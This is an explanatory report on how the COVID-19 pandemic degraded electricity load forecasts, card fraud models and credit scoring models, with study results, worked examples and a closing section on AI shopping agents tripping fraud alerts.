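The lockdowns lowered electricity demand and changed its daily pattern. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (Ruan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that peak demand in seven US electricity markets was on average 8.1% lower in April 2020 than it would have been without the pandemic, 7.9% lower in May and 3.0% lower in June. The April drop ranged from 3.4% in Texas to just over 10% in New York and the Midwest. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19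 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compared demand in Boston on 20 March 2019 and 20 March 2020, two weekdays with similar weather. Demand had two clear peaks in 2019 but was nearly flat in 2020, with a small peak in the early evening.

### The French additive model

EDF, France's main electricity provider, relies chiefly on generalised additive models, which forecast load as a sum of separate effects. Three of its researchers tested such a model on national data in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). They fitted 48 versions, one for each half-hour of the day, all with the same form:

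load = c(day) + b(day) × load one day earlier + g × load one week earlier + f₁(date) + f₂(time of year) + temperature effects + error

The constant c differs by day of the week, with separate values for summer and winter time. The slope b also depends on the day of the week, because Monday's load is normally well above Sunday's and Saturday's is below Friday's. The functions f₁ and f₂ are smooth curves that capture the long-term trend and the seasons. The temperature effects use the current temperature and slow-moving averages of it, since buildings take time to warm up and cool down.

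During the lockdown the daily load curve in France came to resemble that of an ordinary Saturday, whatever the day. The model kept predicting too much, even though it had the previous day's load as an input. A simplified version shows why. Suppose load at some hour is normally 60 gigawatts (GW) and the model is

forecast = 0.6 × yesterday's load + 24

where the 24 comes from the calendar and the temperature. When load is 60, the forecast is 60. If load drops to 50 and stays there, the forecast is 54 every day, which is 8% too high however long the lockdown lasts. The error goes away only if someone changes the 0.6 or the 24. The weekly pattern made things worse. In the training data load jumped every Monday as people went back to work, so the model added a jump to Mondays when most of them were still at home.

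Obst and colleagues fitted the model to data from January 2012 to August 2019. Its MAPE was 1.39% from 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 4.83% from 16 March to 15 April, and 3.12% from 16 April to 7 June. The official lockdown began on 17 March, but they started the second period on the 16th because behaviour had already changed. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand in the first weeks of the lockdown.

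The researchers then tried to repair the model. The table gives the MAPE of the main methods in each period.

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
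| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| "Saturday" model | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Combination without "Saturday" model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with "Saturday" model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

### The Kalman filter with a break

A lockdown's first weeks supply too little data to fit a whole new model. The researchers therefore kept the fitted effects as they were and multiplied each one by a weight that could change from day to day. This left only ten numbers to adjust for each half-hour:

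load on day t = θₜ · f(xₜ) + noise

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + random change

Here f(xₜ) is the list of effects for that day and θₜ is the list of weights. The Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. After each day's load is known, it adjusts the weights by the forecast error multiplied by a "gain", which is larger when the weights are more uncertain.

In the simplest case, there is one effect that always equals 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. The gain is then P/(P + 1), where P is the variance of the weight estimate, and each update reduces P to the same value. Starting from P = 1, the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. By March 2020, a filter that had run since January 2012 would have processed about 3,000 days of data, so its gain would be about 1/3,000 and it would barely react to the lockdown. This matches the French result, in which a filter that assumed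 constant weights had an error of 4.81% in the first month, almost the same as the uncorrected model's 4.83%.

To address this, the researchers added a large amount of uncertainty to the weights once, at the start of the lockdown. In the simple case, this brings P back to about 1, and the filter then removes half of a lasting error after one day and nine tenths after nine days. With this break, the constant-weight filter's error fell to 2.79% in the first month and 1.59% afterwards. A filter that also allowed small random daily changes did about as well, with errors of 2.73% and 1.62%. Without the break, the second filter's error was 3.66% in the first month, because the researchers had set the size of the daily changes based on calmer years.

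People supplied the date of the break. That was reasonable here because the government had announced the lockdown, so EDF's staff could have entered the same date. Many changes in behaviour are unannounced, and software then has to find the date in the data.

### Fine-tuning and the transfer from Italy

Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's coefficients, including those inside the curves. Each day the researchers started from the historical values and took 50 to 100 small steps, each reducing the squared error on the days since the lockdown began. Limiting the number of steps kept the coefficients close to their old values, so a few weeks of data could not distort them badly. The errors were 2.78% in the first month and 1.80% afterwards, slightly higher than those of the Kalman filter with a break.

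At the evening half-hour the researchers examined, only the coefficients on past load changed noticeably. The coefficients on the previous day's load fell for working days, most for Monday, and rose for weekends, most for Saturday. In the old model, load dropped from Friday to Saturday, but Friday's load was now already low. The coefficient on the previous week's load also fell, because demand was declining from week to week.

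Neither method helps much on the first day, when there is no lockdown data to learn from. But Italy had locked down on 9 March, a week before France. The researchers built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They multiplied these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French coefficients, except for the seasonal curve, which differs between countries.

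The model transferred from Italian data gave the best forecasts of French demand on 16 and 17 March. Its root mean squared error, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1,984 megawatts (MW), compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the standard model. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and by the final period the transferred model had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the uncorrected model. Fine-tuning it on French data reduced the error to 1.72%, so a correction from another country can be useful if local data soon replaces it.

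### Combining forecasts

The researchers also combined their twelve models into a weighted average. An algorithm raised the weights of models that would have improved recent combined forecasts and lowered the rest. One of the twelve was the standard model run as if every day were a Saturday. Its own error in the first month was 6.09%, higher than that of the standard model used normally. But adding it to the combination cut the combination's error that month from 3.01% to 2.54%, the lowest of any method.

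The Saturday model improved the combined forecast because it predicted too little load in the first weeks, while most of the other models predicted too much. It probably did so because it subtracted the usual Friday-to-Saturday drop from load that had already fallen. If true load is 50 GW and two models forecast 52 and 53, any weighted average of them is too high. With a third model that forecasts 47, putting 60% of the weight on the 52 and 40% on the 47 gives exactly 50.

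By the final period, the other models had adapted and there was less bias to cancel, so the combination did slightly worse with the Saturday model (1.49% error) than without it (1.44%). Both errors were close to the 1.28% that the combination achieved before the lockdown. Even the best method had twice its normal error in the first month, but about a month of data was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

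These errors are probably lower than a working forecaster would have achieved, because the tests used observed temperatures and a real forecast has to use predicted ones. All the methods had this advantage, so the comparison between them is still informative. The researchers also developed their methods after seeing the lockdown data, including the resemblance to Saturdays that suggested the Saturday model. The "before" period covers autumn and winter, not an earlier spring, but a rise from 1.39% to 4.83% is probably too large for the season to explain.

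### Weekend data in New York

Training on weekends, which lockdown demand resembled, also improved forecasts in New York State. Wang and Wang trained three kinds of neural network on data from before the state's stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020 and used them to forecast demand over the next ten weeks. Errors rose from about 3% to between 4.5% and 5.3%. When they trained the same networks only on weekends from before the order, the errors were between 3.9% and 4.1%.

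The paper's main comparison is with the network that had done worst of the three, whose error fell from 5.32% to 3.85%. The best network's error fell less, from 4.48% to 4.04%. Still, this remedy needs no lockdown data, so an operator can use it on the first day of a lockdown.

### Data on people's movements

The loss of forecast accuracy varied from place to place. Chen and colleagues compared the published day-ahead forecasts for California and Germany on randomly chosen days in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020. Germany's were 3.51% too low in 2019 and 2.49% too high in 2020, so its errors were no larger during the lockdown. But Germany's forecasts had risen by six percentage points relative to actual load, more than California's, and may have ended up closer to the actual load partly because they had been too low before.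 By April 2020, people in both places had mostly stayed at home for a month, and staff had already adjusted the forecasts by hand.

The usual inputs to electricity demand forecasts, such as the weather and the calendar, do not show whether people are at home. Chen, Yang and Zhang added data that Google and Apple had begun to publish from mobile phones, such as visits to workplaces and requests for driving directions. Nobody forecast these figures, so the model used today's movements to predict tomorrow's load. The data covered only a few months of 2020, so the researchers trained networks for several regions together, sharing the early layers and giving each region its own final layers. Data from a region that had reopened could then inform the forecasts for one that was still locked down.

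Four versions of a neural network were tested on the first half of May 2020. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for five of the twelve regions and the average over all twelve.

| Region | Trained on 2018–2019 | Retrained on 15 February to 30 April 2020 | Retrained with mobility data | Mobility data and joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 15.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
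| Boston | 6.6% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| California | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 7.7% | 7.8% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| France | 22.7% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Average of 12 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |

Retraining on recent data alone made the forecasts worse in seven of the twelve regions. Instacart had also cut its training window sharply, but it had a stream of reports from shoppers in many stores. Each region here had only about 1,800 hourly load values to train a large network. The retrained networks did better in the first test week than in the second, which suggests that they had fitted the short training period too closely.

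The improvement from mobility data looks large partly because the baseline was weak. The French network trained on 2018–2019 was 22.7% off in May, whereas EDF's standard model, without any correction, was 3.12% off between mid-April and early June. Even the best French network had a larger error, at 4.1%. The comparison is rough because the test days differ and Obst and colleagues had the advantage of using observed temperatures. Still, the study cannot show how much mobility data would improve a good operational model.

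Ruan and colleagues tested three kinds of model of New York City's electricity demand. The models' errors rose from 2.8–4.5% before the lockdown to 8.2–10.8% between 21 March and the end of June. Updating the models with the latest observations hardly changed the errors, probably because those observations covered at most a couple of unusual weeks. The team also fitted a simple linear correction that used the previous day's mobility to predict each model's error, which reduced errors by 25–40%. Like the weights in the French filter, the correction had few numbers to estimate, so a small amount of lockdown data was enough.

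Wang and Wang had less success for New York State as a whole. They added each new week of lockdown data to their weekend data and compared weather, mobility and case counts as inputs alongside past load. The errors were 4.0% to 4.3% with weather, 4.8% to 5.3% with mobility and 5.4% to 8.1% with counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Mobility data thus seems useful as a supplement to weather data but not as a substitute. Case counts are a worse guide because they only indirectly reflect whether offices and shops are open.

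### The IEEE competition

All these tests were done in hindsight, on the first lockdowns. In early 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) held a live competition on its DataPort website to forecast "post-COVID" electricity demand. Contestants received hourly load from March 2017 onwards for an undisclosed place with an average load of 1.1 GW, about what a million people use. For each of the 30 days from 18 January to 16 February 2021, they forecast the hourly load using load data up to 8 a.m. on the day before. The organisers ranked them by mean absolute error, the average size of the error in megawatts, and did not allow outside data such as mobility records.

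The winners were two of the EDF researchers, who describe their method in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021). They first improved the weather forecasts supplied to them, reducing the average temperature error from 3.0 °C to 1.7 °C. They then fitted several models to data from before 2020, corrected each for its most recent errors and used Kalman filters to keep adjusting the weights. In the neural network, they adjusted only the last layer's weights, in the same way as those of the additive model.

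The table gives mean absolute errors in megawatts for the competition period. All the figures include the correction for recent errors.

| How the weights change | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Constant, with a break in March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Small daily changes, with a break | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Larger daily changes, no break | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
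| VIKING (estimates the size of the changes) | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The constant-weight filter with one break was among the best methods for France in spring 2020. In January 2021, however, adjusting the additive model and the neural network with it gave worse forecasts than leaving them unadjusted. The filter's gain keeps shrinking after the break, so by then it could hardly follow further changes in behaviour. It had also relearned its weights largely from the months since March, which did not include a full winter.

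VIKING (Variational Bayesian Variance Tracking) deals with this by estimating both the weights and how quickly they are changing. If forecast errors become larger than usual, it can adjust the weights faster without being given the date of a break. It did slightly worse here than a filter with larger fixed changes, but the researchers had chosen the size of those changes using data from 2020. The version in the table also includes improvements they made after the competition.

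A weighted combination of 28 adapted models had an error of 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single model. De Vilmarest and Goude's competition entry had an error of 10.84 MW, about 1% of average load. They kept changing their method during the competition. They averaged in a simple benchmark for two days and found that this increased the error, and on 8 February they relied entirely on the model that had done best the week before. They calculated that their initial method, left unchanged, would have had an error of 10.51 MW. They concluded that they had judged models over too short a period and should have trusted the automatic weights.

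Florian Ziel, who came third, combined models trained on different amounts of old data instead of choosing one amount to keep. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes fitting each type of model to eight training windows, from 28 to 1,123 days long. Short windows adapt to recent behaviour, while long ones include several winters and holiday seasons. Ziel then selected and weighted the models by their recent accuracy. For 1 February 2021 the procedure chose five models, including two fitted to about three years of data, one to about three months and one to seven months. The combination's error on recent validation data was about 10% lower than that of the best single model.

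Neural networks and tree-based methods did not improve Ziel's combination. He also notes that the organisers found no statistically significant difference between the top three entries, so the ranking is not good evidence that state-space models are better than his approach. Both approaches constantly reweight models with different strengths.

### Using data from 2020 in later models

Day-ahead forecasts can recover from a sudden change in demand because each day's error can be used to correct the next forecast. A forecast for the whole of the next year can't be corrected this way, and it can project a temporary drop in demand as a lasting one.

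Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, found this problem in a study of 24 European countries with data from 2015 to 2024. Their model forecasts up to a year ahead from the previous four years of data. As well as weather, seasons and holidays, it includes a "level", which represents slow changes in demand such as those caused by economic growth. The model updates the level each week and carries its last value forward unchanged:

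new level = old level + α × (latest week's value − old level)

For France, α averaged 0.33, so the level moves a third of the way towards each new week's value. The French lockdown lasted about eight weeks, long enough for the level to absorb 96% of a steady drop, which was an estimated 5.6 GW. If demand had then returned to normal at once, the level would still have been about 3.6 GW too low a week later, and a forecast made then would have carried the shortfall through the next 52 weeks. Demand did rebound quickly after the restrictions ended, and forecasts made in spring 2020 were too low for much of the following year.

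Zimmermann and Ziel added an indicator equal to 1 in any week with a lockdown and 0 otherwise, so that the model could treat those weeks as exceptions. They call this version an "oracle" because it uses lockdown dates that nobody could have known in advance. Even so, it reduced the average error over all the test forecasts only modestly, from 3.76 GW to 3.60 GW in France and from 2.32 GW to 2.29 GW in Germany. Leaving the level out altogether gave a lower error in France, 3.53 GW, but a higher one in Germany, 2.40 GW.

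The researchers nevertheless argue for keeping the level, because demand sometimes shifts permanently and a model without a level would miss this. They suggest combining the model with others whose level gradually returns to normal. They also doubt that the Kalman filter would help much at this range, because the competition tested it only on short-term forecasts and a single wave of the pandemic.

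Lockdown data is now dropping out of some forecasters' training sets as time passes. Load models usually train on three to five years of history, according to Obst and colleagues. A model refitted in December 2026 on the last five years would include no data from spring 2020, though one with a longer history would.

Models that keep the old data can allow its effects to vary over time. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, do this with an additive model in which each effect has its own multiplier that changes smoothly:

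load = h₀(t) + Σ (1 + hⱼ(t)) × gⱼ(xⱼ)

The curve gⱼ describes the usual effect of an input such as temperature, and the multiplier hⱼ(t) describes how much stronger or weaker that effect is at time t. Data from 2020 can then help estimate the curves, while the multipliers account for what was peculiar to that year. The model's form is close to the one behind the Kalman filter, but the method finds the best-fitting curves and multipliers directly, without step-by-step approximation. The competition's data has become a standard test for such work. For example, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) uses it to compare methods for forecasting demand one hour ahead across the break in March 2020.

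Including pandemic data as an input can make later forecasts slightly less accurate. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (Ghanavati and Mosallaei, 2026) evaluated ten models trained on daily load from February 2020 to March 2022 and tested on August 2022 to February 2023. Their inputs included eight measures based on COVID-19 cases and deaths. The best model had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.87%, and removing those eight inputs reduced its root mean squared error by 1.7%. Three of the eight influenced the forecasts more in the test period than in training, although people had by then largely stopped changing their behaviour in response to case numbers, so the model was applying a relationship from 2020 and 2021 that no longer held.

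An improvement of 1.7% over 165 test days is small and could be due to chance. The 36% increase in error from removing past load is a firmer result. Recent load already reflects most of what people are doing, whatever the reason, and unlike case counts, it stays informative after a pandemic ends.

Grid operators may also want models that staff can correct by hand. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) proposes splitting a forecast into components such as temperature and the weekly pattern. In a new lockdown, an operator could change only the weekly component, which fits the French finding that fine-tuning altered little besides the coefficients on past load. The proposal also covers forecasts for individual points on the grid, so staff could raise the weekday forecast at points serving homes and lower it at points serving offices.

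## Card fraud detection and credit scoring

Banks find out whether their predictions were right much later than grid operators do, so the pandemic's effect on their models is harder to measure. Most public accounts of fraud models in 2020 come from the companies that sell the models, and these accounts include few error rates.

### How a fraud model scores a payment

When a customer pays by card, software estimates the risk of fraud, and the bank declines or checks payments that score above a threshold. Feedzai, which sells such software, described its method about three months into the pandemic. Its software compares a card's spending over the last day or week with its average over the past six or eight weeks. It also checks for general signs of fraud, such as many purchases in quick succession, payments to gambling websites and late-night cash withdrawals.

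In Feedzai's example, Allan usually spends $1,000 a week and Bob $500, so a $1,000 week is unusual only for Bob. The extra $500 need not trigger an alarm on its own, since Bob may have had to replace a broken dishwasher. A combination of signs triggers the alarm, such as a run of similar payments to a merchant with a history of fraud, at an hour when Bob is usually asleep.

In March 2020, many honest customers began to shop in ways that resembled card fraud. People who had always shopped in person placed large first orders with online grocers, and criminals with stolen card numbers also tend to spend online, quickly and at merchants the cardholder has never used. Suppose that 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, and that 30% of frauds but only 1% of honest payments are large online purchases from a merchant new to the card. Fraud then makes up 2.9% of the payments with this pattern. If the pattern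 spreads to 5% of honest payments and fraud stays the same, the figure drops to 0.6%. This change in the risk associated with the same pattern is an example of concept drift, and a model fitted to the old data would still estimate the risk at 2.9%.

The comparison with a customer's own habits corrects itself over time. If someone who spent $50 a week on groceries starts spending $150, the first $150 week is three times the average of the previous eight weeks. The ratio falls to 2 by the third week and 1.5 by the fifth, without any change to the model's parameters. A shorter averaging period would adapt faster, but it would also make a thief's spending look normal sooner.

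### The cost of more false alarms

Because fraud is rare, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate produces many extra alarms. The table shows a hypothetical bank that handles 1,000,000 payments, 0.1% of them fraudulent, and catches 80% of the fraud.

| | False alarms on 1% of honest payments | False alarms on 3% of honest payments |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 800 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
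| All alarms | 10,790 | 30,770 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 2.6% |

A bank that tracked only the share of fraud it caught would see no change, but its analysts would face more alarms, as hospital staff did when sepsis alerts multiplied. If they had time to review 10,790 alarms and picked them at random, they would now reach only about 280 of the 800 frauds.

Fewer staff were also available in spring 2020. In *Top 5 Fraud Manager Considerations During COVID-19*, FICO, an American company that sells credit scores and fraud software, warned banks to expect fewer people in the office and trouble reaching fraud systems from home. It suggested letting software resolve more cases automatically.

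### Late chargebacks and changing criminals

Banks learn of much card fraud through chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. A false alarm can come to light within minutes because the customer calls to complain, but a chargeback often arrives weeks after the payment. Recent records therefore understate fraud. If cardholders had reported 40% of March's frauds by 1 April, a bank that refitted its model that day would train it to treat the other 60% as honest payments. Because of this delay, a fraud team could not safely follow Instacart in cutting its training window to ten days.

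Banks can compare payments from different days without waiting for chargebacks. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes a method that trains a classifier to tell which of two days a payment came from. The more accurate the classifier is, the more the two days differ. In ordinary times, the method separated working days from Sundays and holidays. With such a test, a bank could have seen within days that its customers' payments had changed, though not whether its fraud scores had become wrong.

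*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters modify an attack until it succeeds, so fraud models face concept drift almost constantly. Honest customers' behaviour also drifts, as it did during COVID-19, but they are not trying to evade the model. Changing one fraud model can also disrupt another. For instance, if a shop improves the model that checks logins, that model stops different criminals, which changes the mix of fraud that reaches the model that checks payments.

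In 2020 some fraud moved to payment channels where card models had little or no data. One was open banking, which lets outside apps make payments directly from a customer's account. FICO reported that fraud losses at one UK bank were 0.778% of the money sent this way between June and August 2020, compared with 0.025% overall. Open banking made up only 0.1% of monthly volume at one large UK bank. If this is the same bank, open banking accounted for about 3% of its fraud losses.

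### What payment companies reported

David Excell, founder of the British fraud detection software company Featurespace, told Heaven in May 2020 that the pandemic had not affected its models too badly. People still used Amazon and Netflix, and they had stopped buying expensive items or spending in new places, the behaviour that usually raises suspicion. Excell called the new pattern "a contraction of their old habits". Engineers had to step in only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools, which was unusual enough to set off alarms.

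In *Only The Adaptive Survive*, Excell later gave a rather different explanation. He wrote that card-not-present payments, such as those made online, were 81% higher on 1 April 2020 than the month before, which is hard to reconcile with a contraction of old habits. He also reported that fraud detection rates stayed stable, and credited the software's customer profiles, which began adapting within 48 hours of the lockdowns. Detection rates don't account for false alarms, as the table above shows, where the rate is 80% in both columns.

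Featurespace's *TSYS Hero Story* (2022) describes a card issuer whose old system blocked 10 genuine payments for each fraud it stopped in shops and 23 for each fraud it stopped online. With Featurespace's software, the ratios fell to 3 in shops and 6 online, so precision for online payments rose from about 4% to 14%. Because this compares two products, it doesn't show how either one's accuracy changed after March 2020. The document also claims "unrivalled model stability" through the pandemic but gives no figure to support this.

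Feedzai reported that it had not changed any thresholds. Payments fell steeply in every sector except groceries and alcohol, and its models treated cards with less activity as less risky. The training data already included large grocery orders, because some customers had always placed them, as well as peaks such as Black Friday.

The company said that its alert rate and its number of alerts were both stable, which is impossible if payments fell steeply. It also found that the amount of fraud stayed about the same, so fraud became a larger share of payments. If the illustrative bank's payments fell to 700,000 while it still had 1,000 frauds and 10,790 alarms, precision would remain 7.4%, but the share of honest payments flagged would rise from 1% to 1.4%.

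Central Banking's *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* is less favourable. Banks reported a sharp rise in fraud, and detection systems that relied on past behaviour performed poorly and produced false alarms. Both accounts could be accurate, because the banks may have used older systems whose customer profiles updated slowly. But vendors have a commercial reason to describe their models as stable, and nobody appears to have published the monthly false-alarm rates needed to check their claims.

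### A French bank's payments

The most useful academic measurement points to a large loss of accuracy. Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues analysed online card payments recorded by a major French bank from 2018 to 2021 in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023). The data covered two unnamed countries, with 3 million and 20 million payments. They trained LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to the one Instacart used, on three quarters of the 2018–2019 payments. They tested it on the remaining quarter and, without retraining it, on payments from 2020–2021.

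They also tested anomaly detection methods, which learn only what legitimate payments look like and flag anything unusual. The table gives results for LightGBM and two of these methods, ECOD and KNN.

| Method and measure | Country A, 2018–2019 | Country A, 2020–2021 | Country B, 2018–2019 | Country B, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, AUPR | 0.187 | 0.003 | 0.348 | 0.027 |
| LightGBM, AUROC | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
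| ECOD, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| KNN, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The bank kept its fraud rate confidential, but the results suggest that the rate changed little. Random guessing has an AUPR close to the fraud rate, and the methods that did little better than guessing scored about 0.002 in country A and 0.007 in country B in both periods. The fall in LightGBM's AUPR therefore reflects a loss of accuracy rather than a change in the fraud rate. In country A, its AUPR ended up only about twice that of guessing.

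In theory, anomaly detection should work well against new criminal tactics as long as honest behaviour stays the same. In 2020 honest behaviour changed, and KNN lost much of its limited accuracy. ECOD's performance declined less, but it had been poor from the start. LightGBM still ranked payments better than any of the anomaly detection methods in 2020–2021, and Thimonier and colleagues recommend refitting it when the data shift.

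The study cannot show how much of the decline the pandemic caused. It merged two separate datasets, one for each period, so any difference in how the bank prepared them would also look like a shift. The 2018–2019 test payments came from the same months as the training data, which inflates the earlier score. The later score covers two whole years, during which criminals would have changed their methods even without the pandemic. A score for January and February 2020 would have helped separate these causes.

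### Credit scores and payment relief

A credit scoring model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, which lenders often define as falling at least 90 days behind on payments. In 2020 governments and banks let many borrowers postpone payments, and governments also supported people's incomes. Unemployment rose sharply, but many people who lost their jobs had no missed payments on record.

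Suppose 100 borrowers lose their jobs, and in an ordinary recession 30 of them would default. If 25 of those 30 get a payment holiday, the lender records only five defaults. A model refitted to these records would put the risk after a job loss at 5% instead of 30%, and it would greatly underestimate defaults once the relief ended.

Relief worked in two ways that are hard to tell apart in the records. Income support prevented some defaults altogether, so the true risk for a borrower with a given record fell for a time. A payment holiday might only postpone a default, leaving the borrower still in trouble and the label misleading. Using more recent data helps a model capture the change in risk but can also add misleading labels.

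Models that forecast total losses from the state of the economy had the opposite problem, because they still relied on the old link between unemployment and default. deRitis (2020), in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, reported in August that the jump in US unemployment had led models to predict a large increase in defaults that had not happened. Credit teams were rebuilding their models to account for other income, such as government payments.

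Engelmann, in *Modeling credit risk in the presence of central bank and government intervention*, calls the predictions of such models highly inaccurate for 2020 and 2021. He argues that time-series methods cannot solve the problem, and proposes adding government intervention explicitly to the one-factor model behind the international Basel rules on bank capital. That model describes the economy with a single number, Z, which is 0 in a typical year and negative in a bad one:

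P(default | Z) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Z) / √(1 − ρ) )

Here p is the long-run default rate, ρ measures how closely borrowers' finances move together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 2% and ρ = 0.15, a severe recession (Z = −2) gives a default rate of 8.3%. If relief offsets two thirds of the shock, Z is effectively −0.67 and the rate is 2.6%. An analyst who leaves out relief sees few defaults in a severe recession and may conclude that recessions hardly affect defaults. Including relief as a separate term preserves the link between the economy and default for the next recession.

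### The Bank of England survey

The Bank of England asked banks about their machine-learning models in August 2020. In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report that around 35% of banks saw a negative impact on model performance. They think the likely causes were large economic movements, such as rising unemployment, and mortgage payment holidays, which also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

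Twenty-six banks, 17 of them British, answered the survey reported in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). Together they held about 88% of UK bank assets, and the 35% figure represents about nine of them. The survey confirms that the problem went beyond a few anecdotes, but it cannot show how much accuracy the banks lost, because they reported only whether an impact was small or large and gave no error rates. The published results also do not separate fraud models from credit models.

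Half of the banks considered machine learning and data science more important for their future operations because of the pandemic, and none considered them less important. The Bank of England recommended monitoring models continuously over relying on one-off tests. Bholat and colleagues also warned that if many banks buy the same model from one supplier, its failures could affect all of them at once.

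Some emergency lending bypassed credit scores. The UK government guaranteed 100% of Bounce Back Loans to businesses, and lenders made them without assessing whether applicants could repay. Some banks later used machine learning to find the riskier loans.

### Default models tested on pandemic data

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) analysed data on individual borrowers from Experian's Latin American laboratory in Brazil. The inputs included how punctually people paid their card bills and how many credit contracts they had. From early 2020, changes in the outcome and in its relationship to the inputs made up a larger share of the total shift in the data, which is consistent with concept drift. The study's tentative explanation is that borrowers were given longer payment terms and lower interest rates.

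Rau and Shuaib (2022) compared machine-learning methods on peer-to-peer loans, which individuals make to one another through a website, from 2017 to 2021. Defaults on short loans were much harder to predict than defaults on long ones, particularly during the pandemic. Short loans require larger repayments relative to income, so a sudden loss of earnings does more damage, and a loan application cannot show a later job loss. But total borrowing and the age of the account were the most important predictors both before and during the pandemic.

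Mortgage studies disagree about how much prediction suffered. Sugandhita (2022), in a master's thesis, found that a mortgage default model became substantially less accurate on 2020 data and that adding economic indicators helped only slightly. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) developed models on US mortgages from 2015–2016 and tested them on loans from 2020–2021. Although US unemployment reached 14.8%, default rates were 0.68% for the 2020 loans and 1.00% for the 2021 loans, compared with 0.83–0.89% for the earlier loans. Economic data improved the models' predictions only a quarter to a third as much as in the 2007–2009 crisis.

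US relief law let many borrowers pause their mortgage payments, so low default rates do not show that borrowers were safe. Codes for this kind of relief appeared in the payment histories of 7.2% of loans from the first quarter of 2020, but the share fell to about 0.5% by 2021. The models use these histories as inputs, so relief distorted both the inputs and the outcomes the models had to predict. Rising house prices probably also kept defaults low, since owners in difficulty could sell their houses and repay their loans.

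Researchers are still working on how to identify such changes. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) keeps the definition of a bad loan fixed and assesses which type of shift the evidence supports, but does not prescribe when to refit a model. A fixed definition alone does not make years fully comparable, because it cannot recover missed payments that payment holidays kept out of the records.

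### Purchases by AI agents

Fraud models now face another change in behaviour, because some customers let AI agents shop for them. Payments Industry Intelligence's *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention* points out that these agents work fast and with little visible human input, so they can resemble the bots that fraud systems are meant to block. In 2020 customers bought different things, but they still did the buying themselves. An agent that shops for Bob at 3 a.m. would show one of the signs in Feedzai's example even if it bought his usual groceries.

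There is little evidence that this already causes many false alarms. In Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns Merchants That AI Shopping Agents Are Triggering False Fraud Alerts* (2026), Chargebacks911 warns that systems are misclassifying agents' legitimate purchases as bot fraud "at scale". The company sells services that help merchants handle disputed payments, so it benefits from their concern. FICO, which sells fraud software, similarly argues in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that existing systems were not designed to verify non-human buyers.

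These errors may also be harder to count than those of 2020. A person whose card is declined usually tries again or calls the bank. An AI agent may give up, choose another shop or change the purchase, and the customer may never find out, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines*. The bank would then lose the quick complaints that reveal false alarms.

Some banks decline purchases by AI agents as a matter of policy, so a simple count of declined agent purchases would mix these refusals with mistakes by fraud models. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive announced in October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). In November, the bank was also blocking agents that shopped with a customer's card number, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America,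 Capital One and Citigroup (PYMNTS, 2026, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*).

The payments company Stripe processes agents' purchases with single-use virtual cards, which have no spending history to compare a payment against.

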